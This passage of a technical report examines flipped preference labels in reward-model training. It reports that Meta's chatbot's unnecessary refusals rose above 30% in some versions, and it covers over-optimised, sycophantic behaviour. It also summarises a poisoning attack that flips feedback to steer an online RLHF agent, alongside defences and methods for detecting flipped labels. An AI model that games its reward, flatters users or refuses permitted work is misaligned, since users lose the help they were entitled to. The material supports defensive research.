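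| Previous round's model | 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restarting from the base model lets useful comparisons accumulate. Each batch weakens the wrong reward a little, which makes the next batch more varied, and after the thirteenth batch the correct comparisons outnumber the inverted ones. Continuing from the previous model multiplies the odds against replies in the user's language every round, until practically none are left to compare. After that, more labels of the same kind would never correct the error.

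A stronger penalty largely prevents this. At β = 0.5, about 86% of replies are in English after the first round, and the ninth batch has 2,380 useful comparisons. Honest labels then regain the majority after two batches with either starting point.

The experiments of Wolf and colleagues fit this pattern, although their reward errors came from limited data. Restarting from the base model was most robust. When they continued from the previous language model, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the model's answers had become less varied. Starting from a blend of the previous model and the model it was trained from did better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

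A reward can also reinforce itself without any wrong labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. About 0.1% of replies got one, often at the end of a friendly conversation. Weighting this reward more heavily in training raised heart reactions by 28% in a live test, but too much optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

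The reward model's predictions had correlated at 0.95 with actual reaction rates across ten earlier model versions. It was a worse guide to the quality of replies. If Meta had retrained it on those repetitive endings, the extra heart reactions would have seemed to confirm that it was right.

### When fresh labels correct the error

Honest labels can correct a wrong reward if the answers in each new pair still differ in the relevant respect and the new pairs outnumber the flipped ones. A developer can arrange both. In the language example, adding 3,600 pairs comparing an English reply with one in the user's language would immediately match the number of flipped labels. If the current model no longer produces such pairs, the developer can take one of the answers from an older model or have a person write it.

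Meta's team did something similar with its Hindi problem. It collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias and chose other training examples from failures in live traffic. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team made several changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new pairs.

Nie and colleagues describe other faults that disappeared over several versions. Unnecessary refusals rose above 30% on internal traffic in the fifth and sixth versions and settled at around 20% by the fifteenth. Emoji use jumped in the eleventh and twelfth, and the team then changed its annotation guidelines and data mix. They call the process self-correcting, but it depended on people who measured each fault and changed the data in response, and without that monitoring the increased emoji use might have persisted.

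Fresh labels may also conflict with old labels that were honest when people gave them. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied live ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn three simple games. They found that the same person gave similar behaviour very different ratings. They attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and expecting purposeful play later, although ordinary inconsistency could produce much of the same scatter. They therefore created preferences only by comparing ratings within windows of about five seconds, and treated small differences as ties.

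A change of instructions creates the same conflict. After seven batches under one rule and one under its opposite, full accumulation leaves the old rule's batches outnumbering the new rule's by seven to one. Training treats this deliberate change just like an inverted batch. A developer who changes the meaning of a label therefore has to remove, relabel or down-weight the affected old comparisons.

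### When a robust loss protects the error

Robust losses down-weight labels that contradict the reward model's current ranking, and filters discard them. If an update on flipped labels has inverted that ranking, new correct labels will contradict it, so these methods may treat them as noise.

Meta's batch results show that an old model's predictions can be weak evidence of which labels are flipped. Its September model agreed with 57.2% of October's labels for static chats. If 16% of those labels were flipped at random, as typical agreement between annotators implies, the old model would contradict about 33 correct labels and 10 flipped ones in every 100. A filter that dropped all 43 would lower the flip rate only from 16% to 11%. For the interactive chats, where the old model's predictions were close to chance, the same filter would discard half of the data and leave the flip rate almost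 unchanged.

An earlier mistake is most likely to persist when the developer continues training the previous reward model. Forward correction gives little influence to labels that strongly contradict the model, so correct labels take far longer to reverse a large margin in the wrong direction. Retraining from a base model with a new output layer avoids most of this problem, because the margins start near zero and the old mistake remains only in the data.

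Methods that learn how reliable each annotator is can reverse the correction, which is worse than ignoring it. Suppose an honest annotator with an estimated reliability of 80% compares English replies with replies in the user's language, while the reward model still wrongly scores English replies 0.92 higher. Each update replaces the annotator's estimated reliability with the average probability that their labels are correct. If the rewards stay fixed, RE-PO's formula lowers the estimate to 65%, then 47%, then 32%, and so on towards zero. Once it falls below 50%, the method reverses the annotator's labels, so honest comparisons strengthen the error. In practice, the rewards also change during training, so the annotator's labels could correct the reward model, or its error could persist.

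FA-DPO, which predicts a flip probability for each pair, has a similar weakness. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that FA-DPO's flip model converges quickly if training begins with an accurate reward model or language model. After an undetected inversion, a developer who starts the next refresh from the previous model is no longer starting from an accurate one.

Some continual learning methods train a model on a stream of data while replaying a stored sample of old examples. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) found that wrong labels in the stored sample make a classifier forget more of what it had learned, because it repeatedly trains on the mistakes. The paper recommends filtering examples before storing them. The same problem could arise in a preference pipeline that replays old comparisons, which is a reason to check each batch before adding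 it to the permanent dataset.

Filters usually keep examples with a small loss, meaning those whose labels the model already considers likely. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) reviews several such methods. Some hold new data in a temporary store and move only the examples that look clean into a permanent one. Another balances how clean the stored examples look against how varied they are. The review also cites findings that ordinary ways of choosing what to store help little when labels are noisy, and describes the specialised methods as either needing a lot of computation or tending to overfit.

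Variety in the comparisons is especially important for a reward model, because correct labels look least plausible to the old model on the newest answers. Holding comparisons in a temporary store is useful if someone checks a random sample of them. If the old reward model is the only filter, it may exclude the comparisons that would reveal its errors.

### What the online theory guarantees

The theory of learning from a stream of comparisons uses a model called the contextual dueling bandit. In each round, a learner receives a context (such as a prompt), picks two answers and sees which one a person prefers. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses across all rounds by not choosing the best answer for both picks.

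Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an attacker see each true label and then decide whether to flip it, up to C times in T rounds. For a linear reward with d features, their method keeps the regret below roughly

(d/κ) · (√T + C),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The quantity κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities, like γ in the bound of Zhou and colleagues.

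The √T term bounds the regret from learning even when every label is clean, and its average per round shrinks over time. The C term's average does not shrink if the attacker flips a constant share of labels. At 1%, C is 100 after 10,000 rounds, the same as √T. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 but C is 10,000. The regret bound then grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the loss per round never falls below 0.01 · d/κ. Di and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better against the worst attack.

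The method reaches this bound by giving less weight to comparisons in directions where the learner has little data, since a single flip there can move the estimate furthest. Without such weights, the loss can be far larger. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes cases in which a standard learner that ignores corruption has a regret of about C√T, up to a maximum proportional to T. By that formula, 100 flips in 10,000 rounds are enough to reach the maximum. The weights also weaken genuine corrections, because the learner has little data on a new slice and so gives less weight to its first correct labels.

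Developers rarely know C, the number of flipped labels. Di and colleagues therefore let the learner set a tolerance, and their bound holds as long as the number of flips stays below it. With T comparisons, a tolerance of √T leaves the main term of the bound unchanged, but for a million comparisons it covers only 1,000 flips, or 0.1%. Covering 1% makes the bound about ten times as large. If the attacker exceeds the tolerance, the bound provides no useful guarantee.

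An attacker may be able to flip a smaller share of labels as training continues, because the learner adapts in ways that leave fewer comparisons to change. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that should learn to move right on an 11-by-11 grid. The attack left comparisons alone when the agent moved down and made every other move look worthless. As the agent came to prefer moving down, it tried the other moves less often, so the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of moves. This resembles the disappearing replies in the language example, where an early error reduced the honest evidence against it.

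One defence collects m comparisons of each behaviour with a fixed reference and assumes that the attacker changes at most C of them. It then raises low win rates so that the agent keeps trying behaviours whose results the attacker may have lowered. In a simulation, the agent chose the best move 97.72% of the time, with and without the attack.

That result is weaker than it looks because the paper's settings are unrealistic. They imply about 8 trillion comparisons per behaviour, which is more labels than any company could collect on one answer. The attacker could change about 5 million of them, or roughly 6 in every 10 million, which is far below any flip rate that a developer is likely to face.

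Ni and Lai assume only one comparison per round, which is closer to how developers collect preferences. They also consider a developer who cares about the worst outcomes instead of the average. If α is the share of outcomes that counts as the worst, their bound is roughly

(d/κ) · (√(T/α) + C/α).

Focusing on the worst tenth of outcomes multiplies the regret from learning with clean labels by about 3, but the regret from flipped labels by 10, because a few flips can affect just the rare outcomes that the developer is trying to improve. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting comparisons by uncertainty consistently lowered regret compared with the same method without weights.

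## Detecting inverted pairs, annotators and batches

An annotator or a script that flips most labels is much easier to find than a single flipped label. With gold items, a developer needs about four to nine answers to identify an inverted annotator, and about 100 to notice that a fifth of a batch is inverted. The best published method for single pairs raises about six false alarms for every flipped label it finds. Comparing new labels with the previous reward model's predictions takes almost no extra work, but ordinary differences between batches can hide even a large inversion.

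### Single pairs

One way to look for flipped labels is to train several reward models and see which labels they contradict. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the ten margins, meaning the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

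They then sorted held-out pairs by average margin and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels on the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% where the margin was near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. Two reward models, one trained only on the tenth of the training pairs with the lowest margins and the other only on the next tenth, did worse than guessing. Flipping the labels in these groups improved both.

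*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a finished language model. Flipping every label that a model rejected (25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR) raised the win rate after DPO from 51.0% to 55.7% on dialogue and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries.

Many of the labels that such a method flips are not mistakes. At a true margin of 2, even a perfect set of reward models would contradict 12 in 100 careful choices. Flipping those labels makes people look unanimous, so the next reward model learns a larger margin than their choices justify.

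Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described for classifiers in 2021, checks each label with a model that was not trained on it. For example, the developer splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four, predicts the labels of the fifth, and repeats this until every pair has a prediction. The method flags a pair if the predicted probability of the opposite label is at least as high as the average probability the models give that label on pairs recorded with it. If that average is 0.65, the method flags recorded labels with a predicted probability of 0.35 or less.

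Influence functions also use the reward model, but judge each label by its effect on a small set of trusted pairs. The influence of training pair i is

−g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i,

where g_i is the slope of that pair's loss with respect to the model's weights, g_val is the slope of the total loss on the trusted pairs, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs.

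Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on two sets of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in the other to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. The table compares influence functions with two simpler scores. The AUC is the chance that a flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than an unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false alarm rate is the share of unflipped pairs that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

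| Method | Length: AUC | Length: false alarms | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.80 | 34% | 0.71 | 51% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.62 | 64% | 0.59 | 70% |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.58 | 70% | 0.53 | 77% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |

The second row is the closest published test of confident learning on preference pairs. It probably understates how well that method works, because the reward model seems to have trained for four passes on the same labels it was then used to check. Influence functions also detected more flips than GPT-4o at the same false alarm rate, by about 5 points for length and 15 for sycophancy.

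Even in the best row, most flagged pairs do not have flipped labels. In the length experiment, 984 of the 15,000 labels were flipped. Finding 80% of them means flagging about 5,500 pairs, of which only 14% have a flipped label. For sycophancy, the figure is 6%. Dropping every flagged pair would discard more than a third of the data in the length experiment and half in the sycophancy one.

The top of the list is more useful. On the original HH-RLHF labels, four people reread the 100 pairs that scored worst for length bias and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. For sycophancy, 55 of the 100 worst-scoring pairs were judged mislabelled, compared with 33 of a random 100.

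Computing influences for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, nearly all spent compressing each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. About 50 trusted pairs were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, but the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the trusted pairs came from another dataset, HelpSteer2. It fell to 0.20 when the preferred answer was the longer one in every trusted pair, so the method mostly flagged the wrong pairs. Such a trusted set would mislead even if all its labels were correct, because it contains no examples of a short answer beating a long one.

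Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, found a smaller benefit from removing pairs when they had not flipped any labels themselves. They used 100 trusted pairs to rank about 8,500 short summary comparisons, then retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model without the worst tenth. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on their 1,000 test pairs. They also removed the posts being summarized, so the model lacked the text needed to judge whether a summary was accurate.

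### Why a model trained on an inversion cannot reveal it

All methods that rely on the model's own predictions assume that it has learned the right order from the other labels, but in an inverted slice it learns the wrong one. In the earlier slice with 80% of its labels flipped, only 27% of the recorded labels favour the better answer at a true margin of 2. A model that fits this slice predicts the worse answer, so filtering out the labels that contradict its predictions removes that 27% and leaves only labels that favour the worse answer.

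Training ten models instead of one doesn't help, because all ten learn from the same labels. Holding out a fifth of the data doesn't help either, because the held-out labels contain the same inversion.

Telling which labels are inverted requires information from outside the faulty data, such as a set of trusted pairs, the reward model from before the fault, or models that other people trained on other data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Removing the pairs on which most of six public reward models contradicted the label gave the highest average rewards. Using eight models trained on the dataset itself did less well. The benchmark has no verified labels, so it cannot show how many flipped labels either group of models found or how many correct labels each group flagged. Public models may also share a bias with the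 developer's annotators, such as one toward long answers.

### Annotators

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can add up weak evidence from many pairs. Suppose honest annotators get 90% of gold items right, and inverted ones, who have misread the instructions or have their buttons swapped, get 10% right. An inverted annotator is then nine times as likely as an honest one to get an item wrong, and an honest one is nine times as likely to get it right. The evidence that an annotator is inverted therefore depends only on the difference between their counts of wrong and right answers.

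If the developer keeps asking until one count leads by three, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1/(1 + 9³), or 1 in 730, and the test takes 3.7 gold items on average. A lead of four takes five items on average and reduces the error to 1 in about 6,600. If everyone has to answer the same number of items, the developer needs nine to keep both kinds of error below 1 in 1,000. A fixed set of four is too few, since an inverted annotator gets all four wrong only 66% of the time.

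Distinguishing a careless annotator who guesses from an inverted one takes a longer test, because the guesser gets only half of the gold items wrong. The test needs 43 items to keep the same error rate. The distinction matters because reversing an inverted annotator's labels makes them useful, but a guesser's labels are useless even when reversed.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items that have a clear answer and look like ordinary work. They tested this with 90 paid annotators. Some got realistic gold items, and others got items containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Passing or failing the realistic items predicted how accurately people labelled everything else better than passing or failing the instruction items did.

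One proposed method selects candidate test items by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, then has experts check them. On most of six datasets, a public reward model agreed with more than 90% of human labels in the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. The expert check is essential in a pipeline that refreshes its own reward model. If the developer selects test items with that model and it has learned flipped labels for some slice of the data, it will be certain of the wrong answers there, and honest annotators will fail the test.

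Checking ordinary labels against an expert's also works, but it takes more items. If an expert agrees with honest annotators 73% of the time and with inverted ones 27% of the time, about 40 pairs give the same error rate as nine gold items. Detecting smaller faults takes far more labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a developer has to check 100 to 500 labels, on three of four datasets, to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who sometimes guesses. The preferred answer in those datasets is often only slightly better, so careful people disagree about it too.

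Their alternative is to give annotators some pairs twice. This detects guessing with fewer checks and needs no expert, but it can't detect a consistent mistake such as an inversion. Ghafouri and colleagues propose combining several such measures, including consistency over time and across different wordings, and weighting each annotator's labels by the result. An annotator who consistently inverts labels could score well on all of these measures and get full weight.

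### Estimating reliability without gold items

When several people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate who is reliable from the labels alone. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, for doctors who disagreed about patients. In its simplest form for preference pairs, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional correct label.
2. Estimate each annotator's reliability ρ as the share of their labels that match it.
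3. Recompute each correct label, giving every annotator's vote a weight of ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using probabilities instead of firm labels, until the estimates settle.

An annotator with 90% reliability has a weight of 2.2, one who guesses has zero, and one with 10% reliability has −2.2. Because a negative weight reverses the annotator's labels, an inverted annotator among honest ones becomes as informative as the others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same idea, estimating reliabilities and true preferences together, then giving more weight to consistent labels when training the language model. RE-PO, described earlier, replaces the other annotators' votes with the model's own margin, so it can work with one label per pair.

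Like RE-PO's, these estimates have a mirror image, and the method chooses between the two solutions by starting from the majority vote. Suppose two of five annotators are 90% reliable and the other three have misread the instructions and are 10% reliable. The majority vote is then wrong on 78% of pairs, so the method settles on the mirror image, in which the three inverted annotators appear 90% reliable and the two accurate ones appear 10% reliable.

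If all five annotators label a single gold item, comparing their votes with the two solutions identifies the correct solution more than 99% of the time. Mistakes that annotators share on one topic still look like reliability, as they do in the agreement formula, so detecting them requires gold items on that topic.

Public voting sites can't easily give their users gold items. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and it tests each visitor's votes against past votes instead. For each vote, the test computes how often past votes for the same pair of chatbots were at least that high. It combines these frequencies by summing −2 times their logarithms, and flags the visitor if the total is too large at any of five randomly chosen points. *SciArena* (2025) uses the same test for votes on answers to scientific questions.

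In an evaluation with 25 anomalous and 25 normal users, the stricter setting flagged 13 of the anomalous users (52%) and one normal user. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90% for the method, but this appears to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The anomalous users had typed things like "hi" a hundred times. The evaluation did not include anyone who votes backwards on sensible prompts, and such a person may be easier or harder to detect.

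### Batches

The previous reward model can serve as a free check on a new batch, because it has not trained on any of the batch's labels. Let a be the share of honest labels that it agrees with. If a share f of the labels is inverted, it still agrees with a of the others, but with only 1 − a of the inverted ones. Its overall agreement is

(1 − f)a + f(1 − a) = a − (2a − 1)f.

The drop is proportional to 2a − 1, which is twice the previous model's margin over chance. If a is 70%, inverting a fifth of the pairs in the batch lowers agreement by 8 percentage points, but if a is 50%, agreement stays at 50% however many pairs are inverted.

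Let b be the agreement after the inversion. To detect the drop 90% of the time, with a false alarm in only 1 of 1,000 honest batches, the developer needs about

n = [(3.09√(a(1 − a)) + 1.28√(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

labels. The last three rows of the table use values of a that Meta's reward models reached on batches they had not yet trained on.

| Agreement with honest labels (a) | Agreement with a fifth inverted | Labels needed to detect that | Labels needed if the whole batch is inverted |
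|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 650 | 25 |
| 62% | 57.2% | 2,000 | 80 |
| 54.6% | 52.8% | 14,000 | 560 |
| 50.3% | 50.2% | 3.3 million | 130,000 |

These figures assume that the developer knows *a* exactly, but developers never do, because a new batch contains new kinds of answers. In tests by Nie and colleagues, agreement with the next batch varied by about 6 points for static chats and 4 for interactive ones, which is more than the drop that inverting a fifth of the labels would cause.

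Collecting more labels cannot remove this variation, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points across the three static batches. If that is typical, an alarm with one false alarm per 1,000 batches will reliably catch an inversion only when it affects about 70% of a batch or more. For interactive chats, the alarm would usually miss even a complete inversion. These estimates rest on only three batches, but a developer can make better ones from its own past batches.

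Splitting the batch helps much more. If a faulty script flipped a fifth of the labels, agreement is 1 − a in that fifth and still a in the rest. With a = 62%, agreement would be 38% in the faulty part and 62% elsewhere, and about 80 labels from the faulty part would be enough to detect the difference. Comparing parts of the same batch also cancels much of the natural variation between batches, because the parts mostly contain answers from the same language models. A developer should therefore compute agreement separately for each annotator, supplier, script version, language and day.

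Gold items avoid the problem of an unknown a. If honest labels are right on 90% of them, inverting a fifth of the batch lowers this to 74%. For the same error rates, the formula above gives 87 items, and an exact calculation gives about 100 because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when counts are small. A hundred gold items therefore detect the inversion as well as 14,000 ordinary labels at a = 54.6%, and their expected score changes much less from batch to batch.

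### Watching for a fault that starts midway

An annotator's overall accuracy falls slowly if the fault starts late. Someone who has answered 500 gold items with 90% accuracy and then starts swapping the two buttons will still have an overall accuracy above 88% after ten more items. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, solves this by preventing a long run of good results from offsetting later errors.

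For a single annotator, the detector is a counter that goes up by one for each gold item the annotator gets wrong and down by one for each they get right, but never below zero. It raises an alarm when it reaches four. With the 90% and 10% accuracies from before, an inversion sets off the alarm after about five gold items, however long the annotator worked well beforehand. An honest annotator sets it off once in about 9,200 gold items. An alarm at three would catch an inversion one item sooner, but would give a false alarm once in about 1,000 items.

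The steps are unequal when the developer is looking for a smaller change, such as an inversion of a fifth of all incoming labels. In that case, the counter rises by 0.96, or ln(0.26/0.10), for each wrong gold item and falls by 0.20, or ln(0.90/0.74), for each right one. With the alarm set at 6.9, false alarms average at most one per 1,000 gold items, and detection takes roughly 60 to 70 gold items. If one label in 100 is a gold item, that is 6,000 to 7,000 labels, so a developer who collects 10,000 labels a week would detect the inversion within a week.

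The developer can use the same counter on agreement with the previous reward model, but a natural fall in agreement will also trigger it. The counter works better on the difference in agreement between two suppliers or scripts handling the same kinds of pairs.

### What gold items miss

A hundred gold items spread evenly over a batch are a weak check on small slices. If 2% of the pairs are in one language and all their labels are inverted, the gold set contains two items in that language on average, and none 13% of the time. The inversion raises the expected number of wrong answers on the gold set only from 10 to 11.6. To find the fault, the developer needs about nine gold items in that language, and as many in every other slice that could fail separately. With 50 slices, that is 450 items. At one false alarm per 1,000 slices, about one refresh in 20 will have a false alarm somewhere, so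 it is worth having a second set of items ready for any slice that fails.

Gold items also can't reveal a fault introduced after the developer scores them, such as a script that swaps the two columns. The developer should therefore score them from the file that the training program loads. This check would have caught an unreversed harmlessness label or a misread rating scale, but not OpenAI's 2019 sign error, which was in the reward itself.

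Someone who flips only labels on a particular target can still answer the gold items correctly, either by recognising them or because none of them concerns the target. For example, a contractor who reverses only pairs that mention a certain company will pass any gold set that doesn't mention it.

### Inversion or a real change in preferences?

New labels may also agree less with the previous reward model because people now want something different. Users may have tired of emojis, or the developer may have changed the instructions. Reversing those labels would train the refreshed model against the new preferences it was meant to learn.

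Obvious comparisons are the best place to start looking for inverted labels. People who have stopped liking emojis still prefer a correct answer to a garbled one, whereas a swapped column reverses both preferences in the data. If the previous model's probabilities are accurate, inverting a share f of the labels lowers their agreement with that model at margin Δ by (2σ(Δ) − 1)f. For f = 20%, agreement falls by 5 percentage points at a margin of 0.5, 15 at a margin of 2 and 19 at a margin of 4. Inversion therefore lowers agreement most where the previous model was most confident, while a change in taste mainly affects pairs that differ in the feature people have changed their minds about, whatever their margin.

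Inversions tend to begin abruptly and to be limited to one script version, supplier or annotator, while a real change in taste should appear across all annotators. Agreement well below 50% between the reward model and one group's labels is also suspicious. A model that has learned nothing about a new kind of answer will match about half of the labels, and agreement falls much lower only if the annotators' preferences have reversed or their labels were recorded backwards.

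New instructions can produce all the signs of an inversion, including a sudden start and reversed labels on pairs that used to be clear. Gold items will also falsely indicate an inversion if their correct labels date from the old instructions, so someone has to review those labels whenever the instructions change. If it is still unclear whether the labels are inverted, an expert can label a random sample from the suspect group under the current instructions, without seeing the recorded labels. About 40 pairs are enough, as for a single annotator.

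### Relabelling, dropping or flipping back

The right repair depends on the share w of labels in the suspect group that are wrong. If the developer keeps the labels when w is below one half and flips them when it is above, the group is worth about (1 − 2w)² as much as the same number of clean labels, by the square law for small margins. Near one half, the labels are worth almost nothing either way, so the developer loses little by dropping them.

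In the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues flagged for length bias, 55% of the labels were wrong, excluding ties. Labels with that error rate have a value of about 1%, so dropping them is sensible. GPT-4 rejected 84% of the labels in the group with the lowest ensemble margins. If GPT-4 was right, flipping that group's labels would give them a value of about 45%. If an annotator gets 10% of gold items right, flipping their labels makes 90% right, for a value of 64%, so dropping them would waste good data.

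This may explain why published results on flipping disagree. Yeh and Li tested flipping and dropping with the same detection methods. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave to Llama 3 8B's answers after DPO on each version of the data. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Public models: drop | Public models: flip | Own models: drop | Own models: flip |
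|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

They tried four ways of finding wrong labels, including a unanimous vote of the public models and a single language model as judge. Dropping the flagged pairs beat no cleaning in 11 of 16 cases, while flipping their labels beat it in only 3. When they read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, many had a vague or incomplete prompt, so neither answer was good and flipping the label could not repair the pair. Some of the flagged labels had been correct, so flipping made them wrong. The scoring model may have similar biases to the six public models, which would favour both dropping and flipping the labels they rejected.

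Min and colleagues got better results from flipping labels, in a test where they had planted the errors themselves. In the sycophancy experiment, flipping the 6.26% of labels with the worst influence scores raised accuracy on all the validation pairs from 64% to 70%. Accuracy was 68% with the data before they planted any flips, but there were only 321 validation pairs, so the difference between 68% and 70% could easily be chance. Their length experiment is hard to interpret. After they flipped as many labels as they had corrupted, accuracy rose from 50% to 59% on short preferred answers but fell from 45% to 41% on long ones. When the results for short and long answers are combined, even the model trained on the original labels was only 49% accurate, no better than guessing.

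A known cause justifies flipping labels much better than a model's prediction that they are wrong. If a script swapped two columns and the developer recorded which script version processed each label, flipping every label the faulty version processed restores the data exactly, including sincere minority choices that a model would have classified as mistakes.

If a fault began midway, the last time the CUSUM counter was at zero also gives an estimate of when the fault started. The developer can flip the labels that clearly came after that point and have other people relabel the ones around it without seeing the recorded choices.

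## Testing a refreshed model before it is used

A developer can measure how sensitive a pipeline is to flipped labels by flipping some on purpose and retraining. This test doesn't show whether the latest batch contains a fault, so each refreshed model also needs its own checks before release. Failed releases at Meta and OpenAI show how a wrong reward can go undetected when most metrics look good.

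### A flip-injection test

1. Copy the newest batch of comparisons and leave the original untouched.
2. Flip 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels at random, each in a separate copy.
3. Make a second series by reversing every label from randomly chosen annotators until the flips reach the same totals.
4. Make a third series in the same way with whole slices, such as languages or topics.
5. Retrain the reward model on each copy exactly as in a real refresh, including the older batches if the pipeline keeps them.
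6. Test all the reward models on the same unflipped pairs, and optimise a language model against some of them.

When testing the effect of label noise, only the labels should differ between runs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares noisy and noiseless labels using the same starting weights, stream of comparisons and test data. In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, and these labels stayed fixed throughout training. If a script chose new flips on every pass through the data, the network would see many pairs labelled both ways, and the errors would partly cancel.

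Results also vary by chance, so each condition needs several runs. *Aligning to Illusions* reports five runs per flip rate for its smaller reward model and three for its larger one. The test above has 13 conditions, so three runs of each means 39 retrainings. A team that can't do that many at full size could run them all with a small reward model and repeat a few with the full-size one. The full-size runs are still needed because published experiments conflict on whether larger models are more robust.

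An additional run with half of *all* the training labels flipped at random, so that they contain no information, would be useful for showing how accurate a model can be in each slice without learning anything from the labels. That accuracy can differ from 50%. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every rating with a random one, their model scored 44.1% on hard chat questions and 66.8% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where it had scored 61.9% with half the ratings replaced. A model might score above 50% in this way by relying on a feature such as length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between reward and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

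### What to record

The main accuracy figure should come from a fixed consensus set of pairs on which several annotators agreed, because errors in single-annotator labels hide part of any drop in accuracy. The set should include answers from the current language model. Testing every reward model on the same pairs also makes small differences easier to see. With 2,000 pairs and accuracy near 70%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each model has its own test set. If they share a test set and rank only 11% of the pairs differently, the standard error is at most 0.7 points.

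Measuring accuracy in each slice takes fewer pairs if the aim is only to find inversions. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 70% to 30% but not a fall of 3 points.

Calibration is easy to compute wrongly. Shen and colleagues point out that if a script always takes the probability of the answer labelled as better, every prediction above 0.5 counts as correct and every prediction below 0.5 as wrong. Even a well-calibrated model then appears to have a large error. They solve this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, labelled 1 if the better answer comes first and 0 if it comes second. Because flipped labels can improve calibration, the developer should also record the average margin.

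To see how a refresh affects answers, the developer can sample one set of answers, use each reward model to select the best of n, and have people compare the selections. Trying several values of n helps, since a larger n is a harder test. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses language models as simulated annotators, includes this test for reward models trained with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped. Label noise caused most of the overoptimisation, in which answers get worse while their predicted reward keeps rising.

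Best-of-n selection doesn't reveal compressed margins, so some of the reward models also have to be tested in reinforcement learning. Accuracy is a weaker guide there. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better language models, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently. The link between accuracy and performance was weaker for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, than for best-of-n.

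In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained some reward models on flipped preferences, though they don't give the flip rates. The table compares three of these with nine ordinary ones. The benchmark has four answers per question in most categories, so guessing would score about 25%. The last two columns are average scores on different sets of tasks, such as mathematics and following instructions, so they are not comparable with each other.

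| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary models | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Flipped, first model | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Flipped, second model | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Flipped, third model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The language model scored 54.1 before PPO. PPO with the second flipped reward model, which performed close to chance, left that score almost unchanged. The third had clearly learned a reversed order, and using it made the score much worse. The ordinary reward models' benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but this made almost no difference to the language model's score after PPO.

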